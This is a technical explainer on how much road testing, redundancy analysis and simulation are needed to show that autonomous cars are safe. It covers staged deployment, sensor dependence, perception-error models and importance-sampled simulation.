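After 100,000 hours without a mishap, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the next stage will also be free of mishaps can run that stage for up to 20,000 hours if P is 50%, 100,000 if P is 82%, and 500,000 if P is 92%. With P at 82%, each stage can be as long as all the earlier ones combined, so ten stages without a mishap take a fleet from 10,000 hours to over 10 million. The operator's initial confidence, P, has to be fairly high, but it can be lower than the 95% wanted for each stage.

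A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than a fleet of fixed size. If cars enter service at a constant rate, total hours grow with the square of time, so a horizon of k times the past hours lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the past service. For k = 5, this factor is 1.45, so one clean year justifies about 17 more months, compared with five years for a fleet of fixed size.

Bishop and colleagues give the example of a 24-month pilot with five vehicles. With k = 5, the pilot's 120 vehicle-months justify 600 more, which gives the same five vehicles a horizon of ten years. If ten vehicles then join every month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

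A zero probability of mishaps is plausible for simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a truck in an open mine, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect much confidence in it for cars on public roads. For those cars, they instead use a belief that the mishap rate is very low. The formula is then accurate only while the expected number of mishaps at that low rate stays close to zero. In their example, the decision maker is 80% sure that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence in each stage. This gives k = 3, so each stage can include up to three times the driving already completed. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After these 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can drive another 39 vehicle-months, which takes just over four months.

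One accident per 100 million kilometres is close to the human rate for deaths, which are much rarer than collisions. The approximation would soon fail for ordinary collisions. A vehicle with an M of 100,000 hours has a 1% chance of a collision in 1,000 hours, and in this model a single collision reduces confidence in the vehicle to zero. The method therefore suits deaths and serious injuries, while an operator can estimate the rate of minor collisions by counting them.

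### Collisions accepted while learning

A fleet that drives T hours will have λT collisions on average, whether it is being tested or is in regular service. Releasing in stages reduces this number for vehicles with high collision rates, because the operator can stop early. The table assumes five stages of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 and 150,000 hours. The operator completes each stage it begins, and starts the next only if there was no collision.

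| Vehicle | M, hours | Collisions if it drives all 300,000 hours | Collisions with stages | Chance of no collision in any stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 74% |
| Borderline | 100,000 | 3 | 1.3 | 5% |
| Bad | 10,000 | 30 | 1.9 | almost 0% |

The bad vehicle causes about two collisions instead of 30. But 26% of good vehicles also have a collision and stop, so a sensible operator would investigate the first collision before abandoning the vehicle.

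One objection is that the company decides how many collisions to accept, but the person hurt may be a pedestrian in the pilot city who never agreed to the risk. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini treat deployment under relaxed initial requirements as a decision about "socio-political terms of acceptable risk". Engineers can estimate λT, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide for the public how large it may be.

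The main reply is that delay costs lives too. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, modelled US road deaths under different release policies, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the 500 scenarios they examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and they save 580,000. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them. (Kalra disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up.)

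These results depend on the cars being safer than human drivers at release, and RAND acknowledges that no accepted method exists for establishing this. Demonstrating a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion miles of driving, according to RAND's formula for comparing death rates. A regulator who followed the early-release policy would therefore have to allow the cars on the road believing, without proof, that they were safer, and they might turn out to be worse than human drivers.

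The gains also depend on continued public acceptance. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes the report as saying that the early cars "would still cause many crashes, injuries and fatalities". Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

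Staging makes the case for early release much stronger. Suppose the vehicle is either the good or the bad one in the table, and it replaces human drivers who average one reported crash every 21,300 hours. If the fleet drives all 300,000 hours regardless of how many collisions it has, release reduces the expected number of collisions only if the probability that the vehicle is good exceeds 54%. With the five stages, 8% is enough, because a bad vehicle causes only about one more collision than human drivers would, while a good one prevents more than 12.

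This answers the objection about total harm but not the one about consent. A city can partly address the objection about consent by approving each stage itself, publishing the expected number of collisions beforehand, and requiring the operator to compensate victims without a dispute over fault. The calculation also assumes that collisions are equally severe on both sides of the comparison and that the cars don't add traffic.

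### Safety cases

The new UN rules require a safety case, which supports a top-level claim with narrower ones. For example, the claim that the car injures people less often than human drivers do rests on claims about perception, braking, maintenance and the operating domain. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, such as track tests, code analysis, simulation or road records.

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, follows this approach. Bishop and colleagues explain that under the standard, the developer keeps updating the safety case with feedback from actual operation. This feedback includes lagging indicators of actual harm, such as a measured M, and leading indicators of how safe the vehicle will be, such as near misses or features of the design process.

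Industries differ in how much weight they give failure statistics. Western civil aviation regulators do not require a probability for software faults and instead accept compliance with good development practice. The UK nuclear regulator asks for two "legs" of evidence, one on production quality and the other from independent checks that include statistical testing. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. Bishop and colleagues consider the nuclear approach more realistic than the aviation one. It also suits autonomous cars better, because their machine-learning software is hard to verify by conventional methods and they accumulate road experience quickly.

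A measured interval supports the top-level claim only as far as the assumptions behind it hold. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that an assumption is true and, to be cautious, counting the system as failing if the assumption is false. Suppose a road test makes an assessor 95% sure that M is at least 100,000 hours, provided the test driving resembled later service, and the assessor is 90% sure that it did. The cautious overall figure is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. More driving on the same roads could not raise that figure above 90%, so the developer would do better to spend the next month checking whether the mix of roads matches later service.

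Road testing can refute a safety case much faster than it can confirm one. If a developer argues from design evidence that M is 1,000,000 hours, confirming it at 95% confidence takes 3 million hours without a collision. But three collisions in the fleet's first 300,000 hours would be strong evidence against the claim, because a vehicle that good would have three or more in only about one in 280 such periods. The developer would then have to find out which part of the argument was wrong, and the operator would have a reason to postpone the next stage.

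## Deriving the interval from tests of separate subsystems

A developer can also calculate M from tests of the vehicle's parts. One method relies on redundancy. If a car misses a danger only when several sensing subsystems fail together, it can tolerate fairly frequent failures in each one. The other method counts perception errors, which are more common than collisions, and multiplies their rate by the chance that an error causes a collision. Both methods require less driving because they assume independence, and the first depends on that assumption far more heavily.

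### Three subsystems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed the redundancy method to reach their target of 10^-9 per hour. Their design uses three separately built sensing subsystems, each based on a different technology, such as cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. An error is either a miss, in which a subsystem classifies a dangerous situation as safe, or a ghost, in which it classifies a safe situation as dangerous and the car may needlessly brake hard in front of another vehicle.

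Let p be the highest probability that any one subsystem has a miss in an hour of driving, and assume the same limit for ghosts. A factor c describes how strongly the subsystems depend on each other:

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

If two subsystems err independently, c is 1. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs, and each pair misses together with probability at most cp², so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². (Adding up the pairs counts the case where all three miss more than once, which only makes the bound more cautious.) The same holds for ghosts, so

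P(combined error in an hour) ≤ 6cp²

For a combined error of 10^-9 per hour and c = 1, p is about 1.3 × 10^-5, or one error in 77,000 hours. By the zero-collision formula, each subsystem must run for about 232,000 hours without an error to demonstrate this rate at 95% confidence. Demonstrating 10^-9 by testing the whole vehicle would take 3 billion hours.

| Dependence factor c | Allowed error rate p, per hour | Error-free hours for each subsystem | Reduction compared with 3 billion hours |
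|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 232,000 | 13,000-fold |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10^-6 | 734,000 | 4,100-fold |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.3 million | 1,300-fold |
| 1,000 | 4.1 × 10^-7 | 7.3 million | 410-fold |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 23 million | 130-fold |

The required hours grow with the square root of c, so a c of 100 makes the test ten times as long. This still saves a great many hours, provided the developer knows c is no higher than 100.

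The table gives 95% confidence in each of the six bounds separately, one for misses and one for ghosts in each of the three subsystems. Having 95% confidence that all six hold takes 371,000 hours instead of 232,000. If the test cars carry all the sensors, the same recordings can be used for all three subsystems.

### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye now uses two channels instead of three. One drives using only cameras, and the other using radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own complete model of the surroundings, whereas many developers merge the data from all sensors into a single model. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) says the company ran a separate fleet of development cars for each channel. On its safety methodology page, Mobileye gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' probabilities, which amounts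 to assuming that c is 1.

Mobileye claims on its product page *True Redundancy* that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors first. (The 2020 article gives the second figure as millions.) The claim follows from the formula if c is 1. Mobileye's 2020 target of 50 million hours between collisions then allows each channel to miss a critical object once in 7,100 hours, and demonstrating that rate takes 21,000 hours without a miss. If c is 100, each channel needs 212,000 hours without a miss.

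The saving applies again at every software update. A developer who changes only the camera software can rerun that channel on old recordings and keep the other channel's results. This would remove much of the difficulty with using old mileage, at least for perception.

Two channels, however, cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, the probability of missing a danger is the product of the two channels' miss probabilities, but their false alarm rates add. With one false alarm per 7,100 hours in each channel, the car would brake unnecessarily about every 3,500 hours. That is probably a good trade-off. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h leads to a severe collision only if the car behind is following at less than 20 metres.

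Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time. Phones with different software will rarely crash together, but both will stop working if they fall into water.

### What makes sensors fail together

The 2017 paper argues for a low c on the grounds that different sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles, while a camera has trouble with weather but not with metal. Cameras and lidar both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the camera then tends to miss objects, while the lidar tends to detect ghosts in the reflections from droplets. Because they count misses and ghosts separately, a miss by the camera and a ghost from the lidar do not count as a joint error.

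This makes complete dependence unlikely, but c can still be well above 1 if both sensors get worse in the same hours, even if they don't share a weakness. If each of two sensors is 100 times as likely to err in the worst 1% of hours as in the rest, c is about 25, even if their errors within those hours are independent.

Measuring p per hour can also raise c, because a subsystem can only miss a danger when there is one. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100 hours and each subsystem misses it independently with the same probability, c is 100 when calculated per hour. If 100 such situations arise every hour, c is 0.01. A developer who wants to argue that sensors are independent would therefore do better to state error probabilities per dangerous situation and then count the situations.

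Some faults affect several sensors at once regardless of weather or traffic. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults in cameras, radar and lidar and identifies cases where redundancy may not help. Software faults, such as a frozen image or a delay, corrupt the data before the car combines it. Calibration faults shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. A power supply, clock or computer that both channels share can also make both fail together. If such a shared part fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, M cannot exceed 10 million hours, however good the sensors are.

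### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when some proposed making critical programs more reliable by having several teams write versions separately and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

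Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

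Individually, the programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at 127 if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Knight and Leveson's failure counts can also be used to calculate c for individual pairs. The two authors in each pair below were at different universities.

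| Programs | Failures of each in a million tests | Joint failures | Expected if independent | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.2 | 151 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.30 | 1,070 |
| 8 and 25 | 323 and 97 | 94 | 0.031 | 3,000 |

Across all pairs of programs from different universities, c ranged from 0 to about 3,700. It was 0 for the many pairs that never failed together and highest for programs 1 and 17, which failed together only twice. If c were 3,000, each subsystem in Mobileye's three-subsystem design would need nearly 13 million error-free hours.

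The students had made similar mistakes without copying from each other. For example, more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, c will tend to rise as developers improve their subsystems.

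Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment's programs were also short, no more than about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience.

A recent repetition with AI programmers had a similar result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies and tested the 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs had the same geometrical error of calculating the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that encloses them.

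Majority voting still reduced failures by a factor of about three. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times. A calculation that assumed independent failures would have predicted about 0.3 failures on average, a reduction by a factor of more than 1,000.

Sensing subsystems have an advantage over these programs because a camera and a radar receive different data about the same scene. But the scene itself can be difficult for both, since a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a parked van is hard to detect with any sensor.

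### Why c is hard to measure

To measure c, a developer has to observe how often two subsystems err together. In the three-subsystem design, each pair is allowed a joint error of one kind at most once in 6 billion hours, whatever the value of c. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take 18 billion hours without a joint error, six times as long as testing the whole car against 10^-9.

Separate tests do not show how often two subsystems fail together. If each runs for 232,000 hours without an error, the records look the same whether the two always fail together or never do. Cars on the road can easily log every disagreement between the subsystems, which helps to estimate how often each one errs. But if both miss the same pedestrian, they agree, so the cars do not log the error.

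In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are very low. They also argue that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, come to a similar result for neural networks. They describe dependence by the correlation ρ between the errors of two subsystems, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If both subsystems err with the same small probability p, then

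P(both err) ≈ ρp + p²

The first term dominates unless ρ is about as small as p. For a joint error rate of 10^-9 per hour, two independent subsystems would each need about 95,000 error-free hours, but with a correlation of only 0.01 they would each need 30 million. The two measures of dependence are related by c ≈ 1 + ρ/p, so this correlation corresponds to a c of 100,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes essentially as much data as testing the whole system.

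In their experiments, pairs of networks classified handwritten letters and small photographs. When the two networks had the same training data and design, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Changing the data, the design and the starting weights lowered it only to 0.58 and 0.65. Training the networks to avoid shared errors could bring the correlation down to zero, but made each network less accurate. Giving the networks views of the same object from different directions, to stand in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to save as much testing as independent errors would. These were simple networks with error rates of 9% to 34%, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't directly apply to real cameras, radar and lidar.

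An example from BMW shows how much of the saving in test data can come from assuming that subsystems fail independently. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the company's system for motorway traffic jams, which lets the driver look away from the road at up to 60 km/h. In its illustration, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses the pedestrian zero times, the second once and the third twice. Assuming the sensors fail independently, Werling and colleagues estimate that the combined system fails in 1.1 of 100,000 encounters, and note that testing it as a whole would have taken about 100 times as much data.

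Yet even if no two sensors ever missed the same pedestrian in those 1,000 encounters, the data alone would show only that joint misses happen in fewer than 0.3% of encounters. This limit is about 270 times the estimate, which is lower because it assumes that the sensors' misses are independent. Werling and colleagues call independence an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for analysing dependent performance.

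### Joint misses by cameras and lidar

Measuring c is easy when errors are common. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last three columns of the table are calculated from its results.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | c | Correlation |
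|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 1.5 | 0.40 |

At every distance, the two detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. The c of 1.8 comes from detectors that miss one nearby object in six, whereas the design needs subsystems that err about once in 77,000 hours. The amount of testing required depends heavily on whether c stays the same at such low error rates. If c remained at 1.8, each of Mobileye's three subsystems would need about 310,000 error-free hours. If the correlation remained at 0.16 instead, each would need 2.9 billion, and redundancy would save practically no testing.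 The table does not show which assumption is closer to the truth, since c rises and the correlation falls as misses become rarer.

Most of these misses would also be harmless. Cao and colleagues count every labelled object in a scene, including distant and heavily hidden ones, and a car usually gets many more chances to detect an object as it approaches. Their comparison also excludes radar. More relevant data would come from cases where the sensors miss an object directly in the car's path for so long that the car cannot stop in time. Developers could collect such cases faster by staging them in fog, at night or with a sensor deliberately misaligned, and could check whether c rises as the sensors improve. They would still have to extrapolate, but over a shorter range.

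### From perception errors to collisions

In the model by Oboril and colleagues, the collision rate is the perception error rate multiplied by the probability of being in a situation where the error matters. An error matters only if it changes a safety decision, by making the car brake hard when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should. The full model adds up these products for different kinds of road, speed and error. In their motorway example, they consider only missed vehicles ahead in the same lane, because false alarms rarely cause severe collisions there. They took the traffic situations from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. A miss matters if the vehicle ahead is slowing down, or if the car would reach it within five seconds.

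| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability that a miss matters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | – | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five therefore leads to a collision. (The paper also gives the factor as 0.176, which is the probability for the middle speed range, but its results use 0.199.) For an M of 100,000 hours, the car may have 10^-5 ÷ 0.199, or about 5 × 10^-5, severe misses per hour, which is about one every 20,000 hours.

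Demonstrating this rate takes about 60,000 hours without a severe miss, instead of 300,000 hours without a collision. This fivefold reduction is modest compared with the one expected from redundancy. The greater advantage is that perception software can run on recordings, so developers can repeat the same test on every new version without putting anyone at risk.

The recordings need labels that show what was really there. At five frames a second, 60,000 hours contain over a billion frames. Labelling them by hand would cost more than €800 million at €0.775 a frame, the lowest cost that Gottschalk and colleagues assume. Automatic labelling is much cheaper, but if the software misses the same objects as the car, the test will not count those misses.

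The model assumes that perception errors are independent of the traffic situation. This is doubtful, because dense traffic hides vehicles from view and also makes a miss more dangerous. But the resulting error is limited. If misses were three times as likely in the situations where they matter as in other situations, the collision rate would be 2.1 times as high as the model predicts. If all misses happened in the situations where they matter, it would be five times as high. By comparison, a wrong value of c in the redundancy calculation can produce an error of a factor of many thousands.

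The factor of 0.199 is uncertain. Oboril and colleagues cite another study of motorway driving in which misses would matter 45% of the time. They also found that the distribution of speeds in the highD data set kept changing as they added more recordings, so the data set is too small to represent German motorways. The recordings also show human drivers, and an autonomous car that keeps a longer distance would spend less time in situations where a miss matters.

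A developer can combine the two methods. With two independent channels and the factor of 0.199, demonstrating an M of 10 million hours for collisions caused by misses would take about 4,200 error-free hours from each channel. With c at 100, it would take 42,000 hours. Because the saving again depends on c, the developer still needs to justify independence between the channels.

### Three misses in 1.4 hours

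Oboril and colleagues demonstrated the full calculation on 1.4 hours of driving recordings (25,200 frames) published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. PointPillars, a detector that uses only lidar, had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Dividing 17 by the 5,040 seconds of driving gives 0.0034 per second, or 12.1 per hour. (The paper misprints this as "12.1 errors/second".) Combining this rate with the motorway factor gives a mean time between severe collisions of about 0.4 hours.

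In this figure, a miss that lasts six frames counts as six errors. Counting each of the three misses once gives 2.1 misses per hour and an M of 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to include error duration in a later version of the model. A very short miss may do no harm, but a long one can begin in light traffic and last until the car reaches a queue. A better model would therefore need both the number of misses and their lengths.

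With only three misses, the exact 95% interval for M is wide, from 0.8 to 11 hours, even if everything else in the model is right. Even 11 hours is about 9,000 times shorter than the target of 100,000 hours, so the detector used alone falls far short of human drivers. But three misses are too few to show whether another detector with two or five misses would be better or worse. The interval would be wider still if all three misses came from one unusual stretch of road.

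The result also depends on assumptions that make the detector look worse than it might be in a car. Oboril and colleagues lacked speed data for the other vehicles, so they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They also applied motorway probabilities to the Lyft recordings, because no public set of motorway recordings was large enough. They present the calculation as an illustration and expect a real vehicle with several kinds of sensors to do much better.

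A better detector could not have demonstrated a much longer M on these recordings. Even with no misses in 1.4 hours, the 95% bound on the error rate would be 2.1 per hour, and the demonstrated M would be only 2.3 hours.

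## Testing with simulated crashes and near misses

A simulator can produce millions of hours of driving without putting anyone at risk, but if its traffic is realistic, collisions are as rare as they are on the road. Engineers can make dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. They can also count near misses and calculate how many would end in a collision. A simulation gives the right mean time between collisions only if the simulated road users behave like real ones. Calculating it from near misses works only if the ratio of near misses to collisions is stable.

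### Why plain simulation takes so long

Suppose each simulated run is a short drive that ends in a crash with probability p. As with collisions on the road, a count of x crashes has a relative standard error of about 1/√x. Reducing this to 10% takes 100 crashes, or about 100/p runs. If a run lasts one minute and M is 100,000 hours, p is one in 6 million. The test then takes 600 million runs, or 10 million hours of simulated driving, which is as many hours as a fleet on the road would need for the same precision.

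### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. It makes dangerous behaviour by other road users more common, then counts each crash as a small fraction of a crash. There are four steps:

1. Engineers fit a model to recordings of real traffic. It gives the probability P(x) of each course of events x, meaning the starting positions and everything the other road users do afterwards.
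2. They choose a second distribution, q(x), in which dangerous actions such as cutting in closely are more frequent.
3. They draw n runs from q and let the vehicle's software drive in each.
4. They give each crash the weight W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x), which is small if its circumstances are much rarer in real traffic than in the test.

The estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. On average this equals the true p. A situation that q makes 1,000 times more frequent produces 1,000 times as many crashes, each with a thousandth of the weight.

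For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one run in 100,000, and the vehicle under test crashes in a tenth of those runs and in no others. Then p is one in a million, and plain simulation needs 100 million runs for a standard error of 10%. If the other car is instead made to cut in dangerously in half of the runs, each crash has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. In 2,000 runs there are about 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002 ÷ 2,000, which is again one in a million. The standard error is still about 10%, but this takes 50,000 times fewer runs.

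Zhao and Peng (2017) described this approach in *From the Lab to the Street*, a white paper for Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles. They said it reduced test driving by a factor of 300 to 100,000, but by then they had tried it in only two situations, following another car and having one cut in ahead.

### Crashes that the simulator never provokes

The estimate is reliable only if q(x) is above zero for every sequence of events that can lead to a crash in real traffic. Suppose that in the example a pedestrian also steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 runs, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian in 30% of those runs. The true p is then four in a million. If the simulator contains no pedestrians, the estimate stays at one in a million with a standard error of 10%, and more runs reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

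Including pedestrians but making them too rare is almost as bad as leaving them out. If a pedestrian steps out in only one run in 10 million, a hundredth of the real frequency, a crash with a pedestrian has a weight of 100. About one test in 17,000 would include such a crash, and its estimate would be 5%, over 12,000 times too high. Nearly all the other tests would give one in a million, which is too low. The average over all tests is correct, but an engineer who runs only one would almost certainly get the low estimate.

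Engineers can prevent such jumps by drawing half of the runs from natural traffic, because no weight can then exceed 2. They would still need about 2 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash with a pedestrian. In *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018) warn of a similar error, which they call "local confidence", in road tests on deliberately chosen routes and times. The results of those tests may not hold for the rest of the environment.

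### The Michigan experiments

Long drives are harder to speed up because the weight of a run is calculated by multiplying together one factor for each action the simulator altered. Suppose it altered the behaviour of eight cars ten times a second for 20 seconds, and each factor was typically 10% above or below 1. The weights would then typically vary by a factor of about 55 in either direction, and a few crashes would account for most of the estimate.

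In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues left almost all the traffic natural and altered only selected cars at selected moments. A neural network learned by trial and error when to make a car do something dangerous, and it received a higher reward when the crash estimate was more precise. The network could learn nothing about crashes from moments without danger, so the researchers removed them from the training data, which left less than 1% of the time steps.

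The table shows the number of runs needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. In the track tests, a physical Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual cars that its software treated as real.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs with importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
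| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were 20,000 times as frequent as in natural traffic, but the test was only 2,100 times shorter. The weights varied so much that about 290 weighted crashes were as informative as 30 ordinary ones.

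Feng and colleagues checked the weighted results by simulating 234 million runs in natural traffic, and the rates of each type of crash agreed within the precision of the test. Nobody can drive 25 million runs on a track to make the same check, so the larger reductions are calculated. The experiments varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but left out other conditions such as weather.

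The Michigan group has since built a fuller test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated drivers make human mistakes. At any moment, a driver may temporarily overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjust the frequency of each mistake until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. The simulator then identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent.

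In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The researchers had fitted the simulated drivers' mistakes to crash statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, or once every 332 miles. At 25 mph, its mean time between collisions was about 13 hours, compared with 13,300 hours for human drivers in the Michigan data.

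The comparison with humans depends on the benchmark. *TeraSim* (2025) earlier reported that the same software had 4,160 crashes per million miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio has since fallen to about 1,000, but more than half of that change comes from raising the human benchmark from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

Both estimates also leave out perception errors, because the researchers gave the software the true positions of all objects. Even with importance sampling, the 2026 test took about 936 hours on several servers to run some 3,500 laps of the route. At that pace, a million laps would take about 30 years.

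Another limitation is that the simulator uses a model of human driving to predict which situations are dangerous for the car. If the car fails where a human would have no trouble, the simulator does not make that situation more frequent, and finding the crash takes as many runs as in plain simulation. This could matter a great deal, because in one study that Liu and colleagues cite, over 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

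The tests can find faults even if the estimated crash rate is wrong. In one roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a car that had edged in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In a separate set of 14 basic driving tasks, the software passed only six. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software avoided a collision in all ten cases staged on the track. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with the car failing in up to 26% of such cases.

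### Learned world simulators

Engineers built the traffic and sensor models in earlier simulators part by part. A world model is a neural network that learns from video to generate what a car's sensors would record next in response to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February that produces both camera images and lidar data. Its engineers can change the car's route, the positions of other road users or the weather, and can create scenes its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo says its software has driven billions of virtual miles, but the announcement includes no figures on how well simulated outcomes match those on the road.

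To keep generated scenes consistent when the car takes a new path, the simulator in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) first reconstructs the recorded scene in three dimensions. It then renders that scene from the new path and uses the result to guide the generated video.

Researchers have published several partial checks of such simulators:

- *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a planner made the same decision to go or stop on 99.0% of frames when it received simulated images instead of real ones. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres.
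- *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) tests the simulated drivers. It compares the accelerations, relative speeds and times to collision of 1,715 vehicles with those in recorded traffic.
- *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) finds that its world model ranks driving policies (the software that decides what the car does) in the same order as a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The comparison counts incidents only within four metres of the recorded path, so it says little about cars that behave very differently from the recorded one.

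A more direct check would test several versions of a driving policy both in the simulator and in real vehicles, then compare the rankings. Two rankings of six versions would match exactly by chance only once in 720 times. But with only six versions, a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.99. A correct ranking also doesn't give M, because a simulator that produced a tenth of the real collisions for every version would still rank them correctly.

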